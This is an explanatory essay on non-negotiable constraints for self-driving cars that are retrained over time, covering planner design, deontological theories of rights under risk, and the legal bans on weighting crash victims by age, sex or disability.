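# Non-negotiable constraints on self-driving cars that learn

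## How a self-driving car adapts, and what a hard limit is

A self-driving car drives without a human driver, at least within stated conditions such as a particular city, type of road or range of weather. Its automated driving system does the driving. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) follows the engineering body SAE International in defining this system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had logged more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

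Engineers train most of this driving behaviour on data instead of writing it by hand, and they revise it when the cars meet situations that the earlier training handled badly. A later round of training can remove anything an earlier round put in, including the care the car takes around other people. Ethicists, lawyers and engineers have therefore proposed limits that should stay fixed through every revision. The best known is a ban on choosing whom to endanger based on personal characteristics such as age, sex or disability. These characteristics do not include a person's position or role in traffic. To judge such proposals, readers need to know where in the car a decision comes from, how the decision-making changes over time, and what a "limit" is.

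### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in front of a self-driving car. Waymo's cars carry cameras, which pick up colours and signs; lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects; and radar, which tracks speed and works through rain and fog. Perception software turns the measurements into a description of the street: a van, a person, a kerb, a lane. Prediction software estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then chooses the car's path and speed, and control software turns that plan into steering and braking commands.

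*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) shows what passes between these stages in a research planner. A neural network predicts each nearby vehicle's most likely position at each future moment, along with the uncertainty around that position. The software first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other vehicle would overlap if both followed their most likely paths. It computes a collision probability only if they would, using a distance that accounts for the uncertainty. It then combines that probability with the severity of the likely harm to calculate the risk. The learned part of the planner chooses only three quantities: how far ahead in time to plan, how far to move sideways, and what speed to aim for. Conventional formulas then draw a smooth curve and keep the car on it.

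The risk figure deserves some caution. In place of predictions for pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin used the paths that people had followed in the recorded data, with random noise added. A car on the road cannot know those paths in advance.

Commercial systems learn more of the chain. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fleet in which perception, prediction and planning are all learned. A fast network merges the camera, lidar and radar data and outputs a set of objects, along with lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, handles scenes where geometry is not enough. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire, and the model can contribute a signal to turn round or take another route even though the lanes may be physically clear. Both networks feed a third, which predicts what other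 road users will do and generates the car's path.

A runtime check comes next. It is a separate component that can alter or reject the planner's action while the car is driving. Waymo says its own check tests every proposed path against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws", and also describes it as AI-based. The two descriptions are compatible, but the second weakens the first, because a limit can be fixed while the component that judges whether a path respects it is learned, like the rest of the system.

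According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further in the same direction with "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla replaced its hand-written driving commands with such a network during 2024. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company made the change because "codifying human values was really difficult". The article argues that the companies exaggerate their differences. Strictly, "end-to-end" describes training in which correction signals flow back through the whole network, and Waymo trains its three-part system that way too.

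A fixed rule about pedestrians needs something labelled "pedestrian" to apply to. Waymo's network produces explicit objects and lane outlines before it reaches a decision, whereas a network that runs straight from pixels to steering has no obvious place to attach such a rule. Waymo makes a similar argument, saying that the explicit objects let it validate a path while the car drives. Waymo has a stake in this debate, since, as Axios points out, the safety standards it urges on the industry also favour the company with the longest record.

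### Three kinds of adaptation

People use "adapts" and "learns from experience" loosely to describe processes in a self-driving car that have very different consequences for a fixed limit.

The most familiar kind of adaptation is reacting to the current scene. The car brakes when a pedestrian steps out, or stops at a temporary stop sign that is not on its map. It responds to new input with the same software, so a similar scene tomorrow should produce similar driving. This kind of adaptation does not change any limit that developers have built into the software.

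In-vehicle learning is a change that a car makes to its own driving behaviour while in use. For example, a car might pass close to cyclists for a month without incident and then adjust its own network to leave them less room. Each car in a fleet could change in a different way, and nobody would have tested the resulting behaviour. Regulators have long been wary of this. In about 2021, a UN working party on vehicle rules was already distinguishing learning in the individual vehicle from learning across a fleet, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. When the same body discussed *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper from CLEPA and OICA, the associations of parts suppliers and car makers, the French expert welcomed the principle that developers should validate software and then freeze it.

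The remaining kind of adaptation is retraining and update, in which the developer changes the software away from the road, tests it and sends it to the fleet. Waymo describes two loops. The inner loop uses reinforcement learning, in which the driving software tries out actions in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for them. Waymo (2026) reports billions of virtual miles in total. The outer loop begins on real streets, where a separate AI model, the Critic, flags poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same events, trains the software on it, and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix. The company sends the new version to the cars only after its safety process has found no unreasonable risk.

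In early 2023, Waymo's cars had trouble with very heavy fog in San Francisco's Balboa Terrace district. Engineers evaluated the same situation with a software version released shortly afterwards and found that it could drive through fog that thick (Waymo, 2023).

The behaviour of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) changes in much the same way, though the product needs a human to watch over it and so is not an automated driving system. Elluswamy has said that Tesla's cars supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which automated pipelines pick the most useful training samples, Teslarati reported. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that one 2026 release changed how the cars park, respond to emergency vehicles and handle rare cases.

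Deployed fleets react to the scene and receive software updates. Waymo does not say outright that its cars never learn in use, but its rule that improved software goes out only after a safety review leaves little room for it. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, a 2024 paper by the Utrecht researcher Chloe Gros and three co-authors, counts it as a weakness of deep learning that such systems struggle to revise their model of the world in real time. For anyone who wants limits to stay fixed, this looks more like an advantage, because every lasting change has to go through a developer and a set of tests. A slower danger remains, which is that an update may change how the software weighs people's safety without anyone having decided that it should.

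### Penalties, hard constraints and priorities

A made-up example shows how that could happen. A planner has two ways past an obstruction with a pedestrian nearby. Path A takes 50 seconds and carries a 2 in a million risk of hitting the pedestrian. Path B takes 60 seconds and carries a risk of 1 in a million. The planner scores each path by a cost,

cost = time in seconds + *w* × risk in millionths,

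and takes the cheaper one. The second term is a penalty, a cost added to an undesired outcome, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. The weight *w* has a plain meaning here. It is the number of seconds of delay that the planner will accept to spare the pedestrian one millionth of risk.

| | Path A | Path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at *w* = 12 | 50 + 24 = 74 | 60 + 12 = 72 | B |
| Cost at *w* = 8 | 50 + 16 = 66 | 60 + 8 = 68 | A |
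| Risk cap of 1.5 in a million, any *w* | excluded | allowed | B |

The car's choice changes at *w* = 10. If retraining lowers the weight from 12 to 8, the car starts doubling the pedestrian's risk to save ten seconds. Nobody has deleted a safety rule, and the developer could truthfully say that both versions take pedestrian risk into account.

In a real system, *w* may not exist as an explicit number. Developers do write formulas that score outcomes and so steer training, which Gros and co-authors call goal functions. But a network that learns from examples of driving also learns whatever trade-offs they contain, and *w* is then only a description of the car's behavior from the outside. Waymo's Critic evaluates safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress and comfortable braking. Retraining meant to cure hesitant driving could plausibly lower the effective *w* as a side effect. Gros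 and co-authors similarly argue that, without an explicit statement of ethical goals, a network may implicitly put efficiency or convenience ahead of safety.

A hard constraint, by contrast, is a condition that every chosen action must meet, whatever the gain from breaking it. Suppose the condition is that no path may carry a risk above 1.5 in a million. Path A then fails whether *w* is 12, 8 or 0, however much time it saves. Developers can write such conditions by hand even when the rest of the system is learned. The International Transport Forum mentions "hard coding the rules that must be observed" as a continuing use for old-fashioned symbolic programming.

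The cap, however, does nothing about risks below its level. A path with a risk of 1.4 in a million that took 45 seconds would pass, and would beat B at either weight. Most designers will therefore want a penalty as well. The cap also gives the planner no way to choose when every path exceeds it. If the pedestrian steps out so late that every manoeuvre, even hard braking, carries a risk above 1.5 in a million, the situation is infeasible, and someone must have decided beforehand what the car will do.

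The cap also applies to *estimated* risk, and the estimate comes from learned perception and prediction. Suppose an update lowers the system's estimate for Path A from 2 in a million to 1.4 in a million. Path A now passes, although the cap and the pedestrian's position haven't changed. The new estimate might be more accurate than the old one, but the cap alone provides no way to tell.

A strict priority ordering ranks rules so that no gain on a lower rule can justify a loss on a higher one. Engineers also call it lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words by first letter, then by second. With pedestrian risk ranked above travel time, the planner takes Path B, and would still take it if B lasted ten minutes. An ordering always yields an answer, even in an infeasible situation, since it can pick the least bad path. Its drawback is that it accepts a large loss on a lower rule for a tiny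 gain on a higher one. An hour-long path with a risk of 0.99 in a million would beat B, and staying parked might rank above every path. Orderings behave more sensibly when several paths can fully satisfy the top rules, such as "stay under the cap", because the lower rules can then decide among those paths.

Researchers have built planners on each of these patterns. Li and Okhrin mention one that ranks road users by priority and reduces collision risk in that order. Another scores paths on several ethical measures, including total risk and protection of the worst-off, and weights the measures according to regional guidelines. The weighted design still trades these measures off against each other, even though they are ethical ones. Li and Okhrin's own method trains the planner to keep expected total risk under a threshold. This limits the average risk, so a single manoeuvre can still exceed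 the threshold.

A hard limit can restrict which facts about a person the planner may use, rather than cap a quantity. Suppose the planner in the example used *w* = 12 when the pedestrian was a child and *w* = 8 when the pedestrian was old. It would wait for the child and squeeze past the older person. A risk cap of 1.5 in a million happens to prevent this, but a cap of 3 in a million would not. Barring the planner from using a pedestrian's age would prevent it at any level of risk.

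Anyone who proposes a non-negotiable limit for a self-driving car that learns therefore has to answer three questions. Which limits should be non-negotiable, given that each forbids trade-offs some people would want the car to make? How can one write a person's right as a condition on paths, speeds and inputs that a computer can test? How can developers and regulators make that condition hold when the networks that supply its inputs may change with every update?

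## Why some limits might be absolute, and the problem of risk

An absolute limit needs a better defence than an ordinary safety rule because it will eventually rule out something useful. Moral philosophers have long tried to provide one. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results than the alternatives. Absolutists are deontologists who think no result could justify such an act. Consequentialists reject both views because they judge acts by their results alone.

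### Rights as limits on action

One could treat rights violations as bad events and try to minimize their total. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and thought it was a mistake. Suppose a mob will kill several people unless a judge punishes a man the judge knows to be innocent. Punishing him would mean fewer violations overall, so a utilitarianism of rights requires it. Nozick instead understood rights as side constraints, which limit what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. The judge may use any permitted means to stop the mob, but may not punish the innocent man.

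This is close to the difference between a penalty and a hard constraint in a planner. A side constraint also applies only to the agent's own conduct. It would forbid a car from running down a pedestrian but would not require it to block another driver about to do so.

Nozick's main argument contrasts sacrifices within one life with sacrifices across a society. A person puts up with the dentist today to avoid worse pain next year, and this makes sense because the same person suffers and benefits. Nozick argued that the same reasoning can't justify making one person suffer for a larger gain to others, because society is not a single person who enjoys the gain. "There are only individual people, different individual people with their own individual lives," he wrote, and whoever sacrifices one of them for the rest uses that person for the benefit of others.

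The underlying principle comes from Immanuel Kant, who argued in the 1780s that we must never treat a person merely as a means. The word "merely" leaves room for cases like a taxi ride, where the passenger uses the driver as a means of crossing town, but the driver has agreed to the trip and gets paid for it. The innocent man in front of the mob hasn't agreed to be used and gets nothing in return.

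A real case of this kind arose in Germany, where the Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use as a weapon against human lives. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* found this power incompatible with the right to life, read together with the guarantee of human dignity, insofar as it affected innocent people on board. That qualification leaves open the case of a plane carrying only the attackers. The court also ruled on a separate ground. According to its press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the federal government had no power to pass such a provision.

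Germany's ethics commission on automated driving drew on this judgment in 2017. It took the court to mean that sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims degrades them to instruments. But the commission also noted that a developer writing software does not know who will be in the road years later, whereas a fighter pilot knows which plane is in the sights. Before any victims can be identified, software that lowers the risk equally for every road user serves the interests of all of them, including those who later die. The commission's members did not agree on how far this argument goes.

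The airliner ruling is therefore good authority against designing a car to pick out someone to kill. It is much less useful for judging a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting somebody, because the court was considering what the legal scholar Oliver Lepsius, commenting on the case, called the "deliberate death of innocent people".

### The charge of irrationality

Consequentialists find side constraints puzzling. If killing an innocent person is so terrible, why refuse to do it once when that would prevent five other such killings? Samuel Scheffler makes this objection precise in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (revised edition, 1994). When we want to achieve something, it is normally rational to take the option that achieves more of it. Someone who wants fewer killings but knowingly allows more seems to have stopped reasoning this way. In the case of the hijacked plane, the passengers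 will probably die within minutes whether or not the air force fires, and the people on the ground may die too if it holds fire.

A deontologist can answer that the objection assumes, without proving it, that the wrongness of killing is an amount of badness in the world that we should reduce. For Nozick, the wrongness lies in what one person does to another, and the victim's claim against the killer is no weaker when other people are also in danger. This view is consistent, which is enough to answer the charge of irrationality, but consistency does little to make it attractive as the number of people in danger grows.

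Threshold deontology is a compromise for those cases. It holds that a constraint binds until the stakes pass some very high level, after which consequences decide. One may not kill an innocent person to save five, but perhaps one may to save a million. Nozick left open, in a footnote, whether side constraints give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Peter Vallentyne, in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, draws a distinction that helps describe the compromise. Infringing a right means crossing the boundary it protects without authorisation, and violating it means infringing it without a conclusive justification. Lightly striking someone infringes that person's rights, but it may not violate them if the blow is the only way to save millions of lives.

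The obvious difficulty is where to put the threshold. If a thousand lives justify a killing and 999 do not, one more life seems to make an absurdly large difference. This may not matter much for a single manoeuvre in traffic, which rarely puts more than a handful of lives at stake. An absolutist and a threshold deontologist whose threshold lies in the thousands would write the same rule for it. They could still disagree about a whole fleet, whose safety record over the years can involve thousands of lives.

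### "Never" when nothing is certain

The arguments so far concern acts with known results, but every drive carries a risk, perhaps a minuscule one, of killing someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that principles drawn from cases with known results are hard to extend to acts that only risk killing someone.

Michael Huemer, in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), sets out the absolutist's choices. Suppose that killing an innocent person is always wrong, and that an act has some probability *p* of doing so. The absolutist could forbid the act whenever *p* is above zero, but almost any act has some tiny chance of causing a death, so this would rule out driving to the shops and most other things. The absolutist could instead forbid the act only when *p* is 100%, but even a car that swerves at a pedestrian might miss,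 so this ban would almost never apply. The remaining option is to forbid the act when *p* is above some threshold *t*, and to allow a large enough benefit to justify the risk when *p* is below it.

Giving a death an infinite penalty does not avoid the problem, because an infinite penalty stays infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor with three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease but carry a 20%, a 1% and a 0.000001% chance of a fatal reaction. The doctor should obviously choose the third, but an infinite penalty for death makes all three infinitely bad. A planner built this way would score braking hard and accelerating as equally bad, as long as both had some chance of killing someone.

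### From two skiers to a fleet

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith attacked the threshold in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), though it looks like the sensible choice. Christian Tarsney restates their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018). Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot that skier. Under your moral theory, you may kill a deliberate attacker but never someone who poses a threat innocently, and you cannot be sure which kind of threat either skier is.

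Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. The theory then permits each shot, whether or not you fire the other. But the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, so shooting both carries a 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person. That is over the limit, so the theory forbids shooting both.

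A fleet of self-driving cars raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Assume, again for illustration, that each ride has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone and that the fleet gives 500,000 rides a week.

| Period | Rides | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ride | 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001% |
| One week | 500,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Two weeks | 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
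| One year | 26 million | 2.6 | 93% |

A 5% limit allows any single ride by an enormous margin. It narrowly allows a week of rides but forbids two weeks of them, although the cars and streets are the same. The table counts every death, whereas an absolutist would count only deaths that wrong the victim. That would lower the figures, but a large enough fleet would still exceed the limit.

One could insist that the limit applies to the total risk. Huemer tests this idea on criminal courts, which convict some innocent people however careful they are. If the risk from all trials counts together, each conviction makes the next one harder to justify, and the standard of proof rises towards certainty. In the fleet, keeping the yearly chance of any death below 5% would require a risk of about 1 in 500 million per ride, and doubling the number of cars would require halving that risk. The rule could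 also lead to more deaths, since grounding the fleet would prevent 2.6 expected deaths, but human drivers might kill five people on the same trips.

One absolutist reply, which Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch give in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, is that constraints protect individuals, not groups. On this view, shooting both skiers wrongs neither of them, because neither faces more than a 4% chance of being wrongly shot. The reply works well for the fleet. If the risk of the 2.6 expected deaths is spread evenly across a city of a million people, each resident faces a yearly risk of 2.6 in a million, which a limit of 1 in 100,000 per person would allow.

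But a limit on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people bear that risk. Huemer imagines a soldier with a 10% limit who can end a war either by shooting one man with a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it. Each city's million innocent inhabitants face only a 10% risk, so the limit allows the soldier to destroy a city but not to shoot the man. On the road, the limit of 1 in 100,000 would permit 800 deaths a year in a country of 80 million. Repeated exposure is another problem. A school crossing warden might meet hundreds of the fleet's cars a day, each posing a negligible risk, and the warden's total risk could exceed the limit even when everyone else's is far below it.

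Tarsney prefers to judge each choice separately and deny that the combination needs its own verdict. He admits that this has an awkward result. If a single bullet would hit both skiers and you can't shoot them separately, you face one choice with a 7.84% risk, and you must not fire. If you could also have shot them separately, you may fire the single bullet. The first case seems to be the normal one for self-driving cars, because although a planner chooses one manoeuvre at a time, a company that sends out an update makes a single decision covering millions of rides. Antti Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, stresses that programming lets people decide in advance how to distribute risk, whereas before they could mostly just judge drivers' decisions afterwards. This makes it difficult to treat each ride as somebody's separate choice.

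Other philosophers would let us ignore sufficiently small risks. Chad Lee-Stronach, in *Moral priorities under risk* (2017), argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance once we add tools like this to decision theory, and Martin Smith credits him with pioneering this approach. But ignoring a risk of 1 in 10 million on every ride means ignoring all 2.6 deaths. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable. A death caused by a sudden fault in a well-maintained car might then count differently from an equally improbable death caused by the car regularly passing too close to cyclists. This distinction matches how people tend to assign blame, but a planner whose software produces probabilities would also need some way to measure abnormality.

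Huemer concludes that we should give up infinite weight. If an act that is certain to kill someone has weight *W* against it, then an act that kills with probability *p* has weight *p* × *W* against it. Suppose *W* equals 100 million minutes of delay, or about 190 years. A 1 in 10 million risk of killing someone on a ride then has the same moral weight as ten minutes of delay. This handles every case in the table, but it is the penalty from the previous section with a very large number, and retraining can erode a large number as well as a small one. Tarsney thinks that such an approach gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology.

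### What an absolute limit could govern

The risk argument is most damaging to rules such as "never cause a death", because no driver can be certain of obeying them. Rules about the reasons for an action are less vulnerable to it. The doctrine of double effect, a traditional rule of this kind, forbids intending harm to the innocent but sometimes permits harm foreseen as a side effect. A bomber pilot can know that civilians are not the target without knowing whether any are nearby.

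Huemer objects that the uncertainty returns when the pilot does aim at someone who might be innocent. This objection is serious in war and on the ski slope but weaker in traffic, where a car should not be deciding that a pedestrian deserves to be hit. Developers can treat everyone on the street as innocent and forbid any plan that relies on striking a person, such as slowing a car with failed brakes by steering it into a group of cyclists. The proposed ban on using personal characteristics is also a limit on reasons, since it restricts what may count in favour of one path over another.

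Limits on reasons leave many choices open. A car that swerves away from five people and towards one does not need to hit the one for the plan to work, so a ban on intended harm might allow it. The German court's ruling seems to forbid more, since it ruled out shooting down an airliner with passengers aboard even though the plan did not depend on their being there. Limits on reasons are also hard to enforce, because a learned planner does not have intentions that an inspector could examine. Inspectors can instead check which inputs it receives, how its developers scored outcomes in training, and how it behaves in tests.

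Absolute limits may also suit procedures. A court can guarantee that it will convict nobody without a trial, even though it cannot guarantee that it will never convict an innocent person. Similarly, a company can refuse to release any update that has not passed its safety tests, or to let a car with a known brake fault carry passengers. People can follow such rules with near certainty, and following them a million times does not add up to a violation. The rules may still cause harm, since somebody may die while a fix for a dangerous braking error waits three weeks for its tests. And a procedure protects people only as well as its tests do, so a company could follow a weak one perfectly and still run a dangerous fleet.

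This is why limits on the level of risk remain necessary, even though the arguments above are strongest against them. Anyone proposing such a limit has to say whether it applies to a manoeuvre, a ride, a person's yearly exposure or the whole fleet, because a design can pass on one of these measures and fail on another. Combining a limit on each person's exposure with a limit on total deaths per million miles would avoid the worst results of using either alone. Because the second limit is measured per mile, a fleet would not break it merely by growing.

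Any exact cap on the risk of a collision will be somewhat arbitrary. Tarsney asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be fine and a 28% chance forbidden, and the same question applies to the cap. This arbitrariness is a problem for a moral theory that is meant to describe where wrongness begins. It is less of a problem for public rules, because a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is useful even though driving at 51 is not morally different. But the people who choose the cap have to weigh deaths against the benefits of driving, which is the kind of trade-off that absolute limits were supposed to exclude. The car's planner can treat the cap as fixed, but regulators should be free to lower it when safer driving becomes possible.

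## The ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics

In 2014 the philosopher Patrick Lin wrote about a car that can no longer avoid a crash but can still choose what to hit. Suppose it will hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Software designed to minimise harm would hit the rider with the helmet, because the other would probably die if hit. Lin's *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a chapter in the collection *Autonomes Fahren*, objects that this penalises riders for a responsible decision and may lead some to stop wearing helmets. Sales of Volvos might fall for the same reason, because the software would also choose to hit cars known for their safety.

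Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* reports Lin's view that designing such software, known as crash optimisation, "seems an awful lot like a targeting algorithm" for a military weapon. A human driver who swerves into somebody has usually reacted by instinct, whereas a company designs its algorithm deliberately, according to Robohub's 2014 summary of Lin's article. In Stanford CIS's *Your Car May Be Programmed to Kill You*, Lin treats this as a moral difference. A pedestrian hurt by a driver's bad reflex is in a different position from one whom a programmer decided in advance to put at greater risk.

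The comparison with weapons is unfair in one respect, because a missile fails if it misses, whereas the car would do better to miss both riders, and its plan doesn't depend on hurting the one with the helmet. The point about incentives is also weak. A helmet protects its wearer in every kind of crash, and crashes in which a driverless car chooses between two motorcyclists must be a tiny fraction of them, so a rider who rode without one to avoid being selected would be in much more danger overall.

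The complaint about fairness is harder to dismiss, because the software treats a fact about a person as a reason to steer towards them. Reversing the preference doesn't solve this. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss Noah Goodall's version of the case and note that a car that hit the rider without a helmet would seem to punish people for breaking the law. If wearing or not wearing a helmet is a bad reason to hit someone, the natural remedy is to stop the planner from using that information.

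### What the Moral Machine measured

Edmond Awad and colleagues asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare. Their website, the Moral Machine, showed visitors a car about to kill somebody and made them choose between two outcomes. The possible victims differed in number, age, sex and social status, among other things, so a visitor might have to choose between a doctor and a homeless person. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that the site collected 40 million responses, in ten languages, from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. Jan Hölzer is a doctoral researcher in Hamburg who also works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz.

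When the results appeared in 2018, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much stronger in a group of Latin American and French-influenced countries than in one that included much of East Asia. Awad and colleagues hoped such findings could help develop socially acceptable principles for machines around the world.

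But the format was seriously flawed because visitors who did not want to rank people had no way to refuse. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran a much smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 participants, that added the option of treating both sides equally. The share who preferred to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to treat people of all ages alike. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists behind the Moral Machine, has explained that the team included social status to highlight the limits of using such surveys to guide policy.

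Equal treatment is a popular survey answer, but it doesn't specify what a car should do when it cannot stop and will hit one person or the other. Treating them equally could mean staying in lane, braking as hard as possible or choosing at random. In each case, the person's age or status plays no part in the choice. Bigman and Gray's participants therefore seem to have been endorsing a limit on the reasons a car may act on.

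Choosing victims by personal characteristics would conflict with human rights law, even if a faultless survey supported it. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and Article 14 requires states to secure the Convention's rights without discrimination on grounds such as sex, race or "other status". A law that instructed cars to spare the young would give older people less protection because of their age. Majority support would not change this, since such rights exist partly to protect people from majorities.

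Some critics add that a fixed preference cuts the disfavoured group's chance of survival in a dilemma from 50% to zero. This overstates the effect, because many people survive being hit and human drivers never gave each group an equal chance. But the objection does not depend on that figure, and it is compatible with modest uses of the data. For example, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* rejects some criticisms of the experiment and presents it as a valuable contribution to the debate on regulation.

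The Convention binds states, so a manufacturer that copied the survey's results into its software would not directly breach it. Banning manufacturers from doing this requires a separate law.

### From an ethical rule to a condition of approval

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drafted the ban that later laws adapted. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included an auxiliary bishop, the president of a motoring club and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. For unavoidable accidents, the ninth of its twenty rules strictly prohibits distinctions based on personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution) and offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable", and people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those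 who have no part in them.

A programmer has no obvious way to reduce the number of injuries without offsetting some victims against others. The commission relied on its condition that the software must lower everyone's risk equally, and compared this to compulsory vaccination. A pedestrian cannot know beforehand whether she will be standing in a group of five or alone on the other side of the road.

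She does know her sex, though, and whether she has a disability. A car that protected women at the expense of men would fail the commission's test, because men would know in advance that it put them at greater risk. The commission did not make this argument explicitly, but it is a good reason to make the ban on using personal traits absolute, even if the rule about numbers stays open to debate.

The argument is less convincing for age. Everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule that favoured the young might treat people alike over a lifetime. But anyone who was already 70 when the rule came in would be disadvantaged by it without having benefited from it when young.

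In 2021 the German parliament put part of rule 9 into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. Where different legal interests conflict, the system must give human life the highest priority. Hölzer explains that if every option would harm human life, the system may not weight people by personal characteristics. Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims but did not require cars to save the larger group, so manufacturers have considerable freedom to decide how much the number of victims should count, although saving more people was among the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine.

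The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) made a similar ban a condition of type approval, the certification of a vehicle model. It applies to fully automated vehicles in certain uses, such as carrying passengers within a predefined area. Point 2.1.1.1 of Annex II deals with "an unavoidable alternative risk to human life", which seems to mean that every available action would endanger somebody. The automated driving system must not then provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Point 2.1.1.2 adds that the system must not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below the lives of those inside.

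The German commission prohibited any *distinction*, which, read literally, might stop a car from even recognising a child during an emergency. Both laws instead prohibit *weighting*, so the car may recognise a child as long as it does not count the child's life for more or less than somebody else's. The EU regulation also drops the commission's list of features, and its 35 definitions do not include "personal characteristics". The case that started Lin's argument may fall outside the German rule, because a helmet is not an age, gender or constitution. It is unclear from the EU text whether the EU rule covers that case.

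In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation to cover automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space, for vehicles produced in unlimited numbers. The ban on weighting still applies to these vehicles, although the new annex does not repeat it, because the amended Article 3(2) applies the parking requirements in addition to those of Annex II. The new annex also makes a choice of victim less likely by limiting parking cars to 30 km/h and requiring them to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path.

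### The 80-year-old and the 30-year-old

Point 2.1.2 of Annex II, shortly after the ban, seems to conflict with it. It provides that "the vulnerability of road users involved should be taken into account" when the car tries to avoid a collision or reduce its effects. Older people are more vulnerable to an impact than younger adults, so taking vulnerability into account could mean taking age into account, which is a personal characteristic.

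Suppose a car cannot stop in time and must hit either an 80-year-old or a 30-year-old, at the same speed. Assume, purely for illustration, that the impact would kill the older person 40% of the time and the younger person 10% of the time. Assume also that the older person would otherwise have lived another 8 years and the younger person another 50. If the same situation arose 1,000 times, four policies would have these results:

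| Policy | Whom the car hits | Expected deaths | Expected years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | always the 30-year-old | 100 | 5,000 |
| Minimise years of life lost | always the 80-year-old | 400 | 3,200 |
| Spare the young, as in the Moral Machine | always the 80-year-old | 400 | 3,200 |
| Ignore age and choose at random | each half of the time | 250 | 4,100 |

The ban results in 150 more deaths here than a policy of minimising deaths, and its defenders should admit this. But the table also shows that "minimise harm" is not a neutral instruction, because a programmer has to decide what counts as harm. If harm means deaths, the car aims at the young, and if it means lost years, the car aims at the old. Both policies use age to select the victim, and point 2.1.1.1 appears to rule out both.

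In a real emergency, the two impacts would rarely happen at the same speed. Suppose the car can hit either the 80-year-old at 20 km/h, after braking for longer, or the 30-year-old at 40 km/h. A planner can comply with the ban by using one injury curve, a formula linking impact speed to the chance of death, for all pedestrians. If this curve gives 2% at 20 km/h and 10% at 40 km/h, the planner picks the slower impact. But if the true risks are 8% for the 80-year-old and 5% for the 30-year-old, it has picked the more dangerous path, because the curve describes an average person and the 80-year-old is frailer than average. The ban then leads to 3 extra deaths per 100 such crashes, fewer than when the speeds are equal, and this time the older person bears the added risk.

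A narrow reading of point 2.1.2 removes the conflict. Elsewhere, the regulation uses "vulnerable road users" for pedestrians and cyclists, who are vulnerable because they have no vehicle around them. Under this reading, the car should take into account that a cyclist is easier to injure than a person in a van, but not whether one cyclist is more fragile than another. The verbs support this reading, since the ban uses "shall not" and the sentence on vulnerability uses only "should". If the two do conflict in some case, the ban ought to prevail.

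The narrow reading would be harsh if it meant that nobody's frailty could count. A car could instead treat everyone as though they were as frail as the frailest people likely to be on the street. A planner that applied an 80-year-old's injury curve to every pedestrian would drive more slowly near all of them, without needing to know anyone's age. The parking annex already does something similar. It requires the car to keep a safe distance from all road users and objects, based on the smallest vulnerable road user it can detect, so an adult gets the distance a child needs. This approach accounts for vulnerability without comparing people, but it makes passengers' journeys longer.

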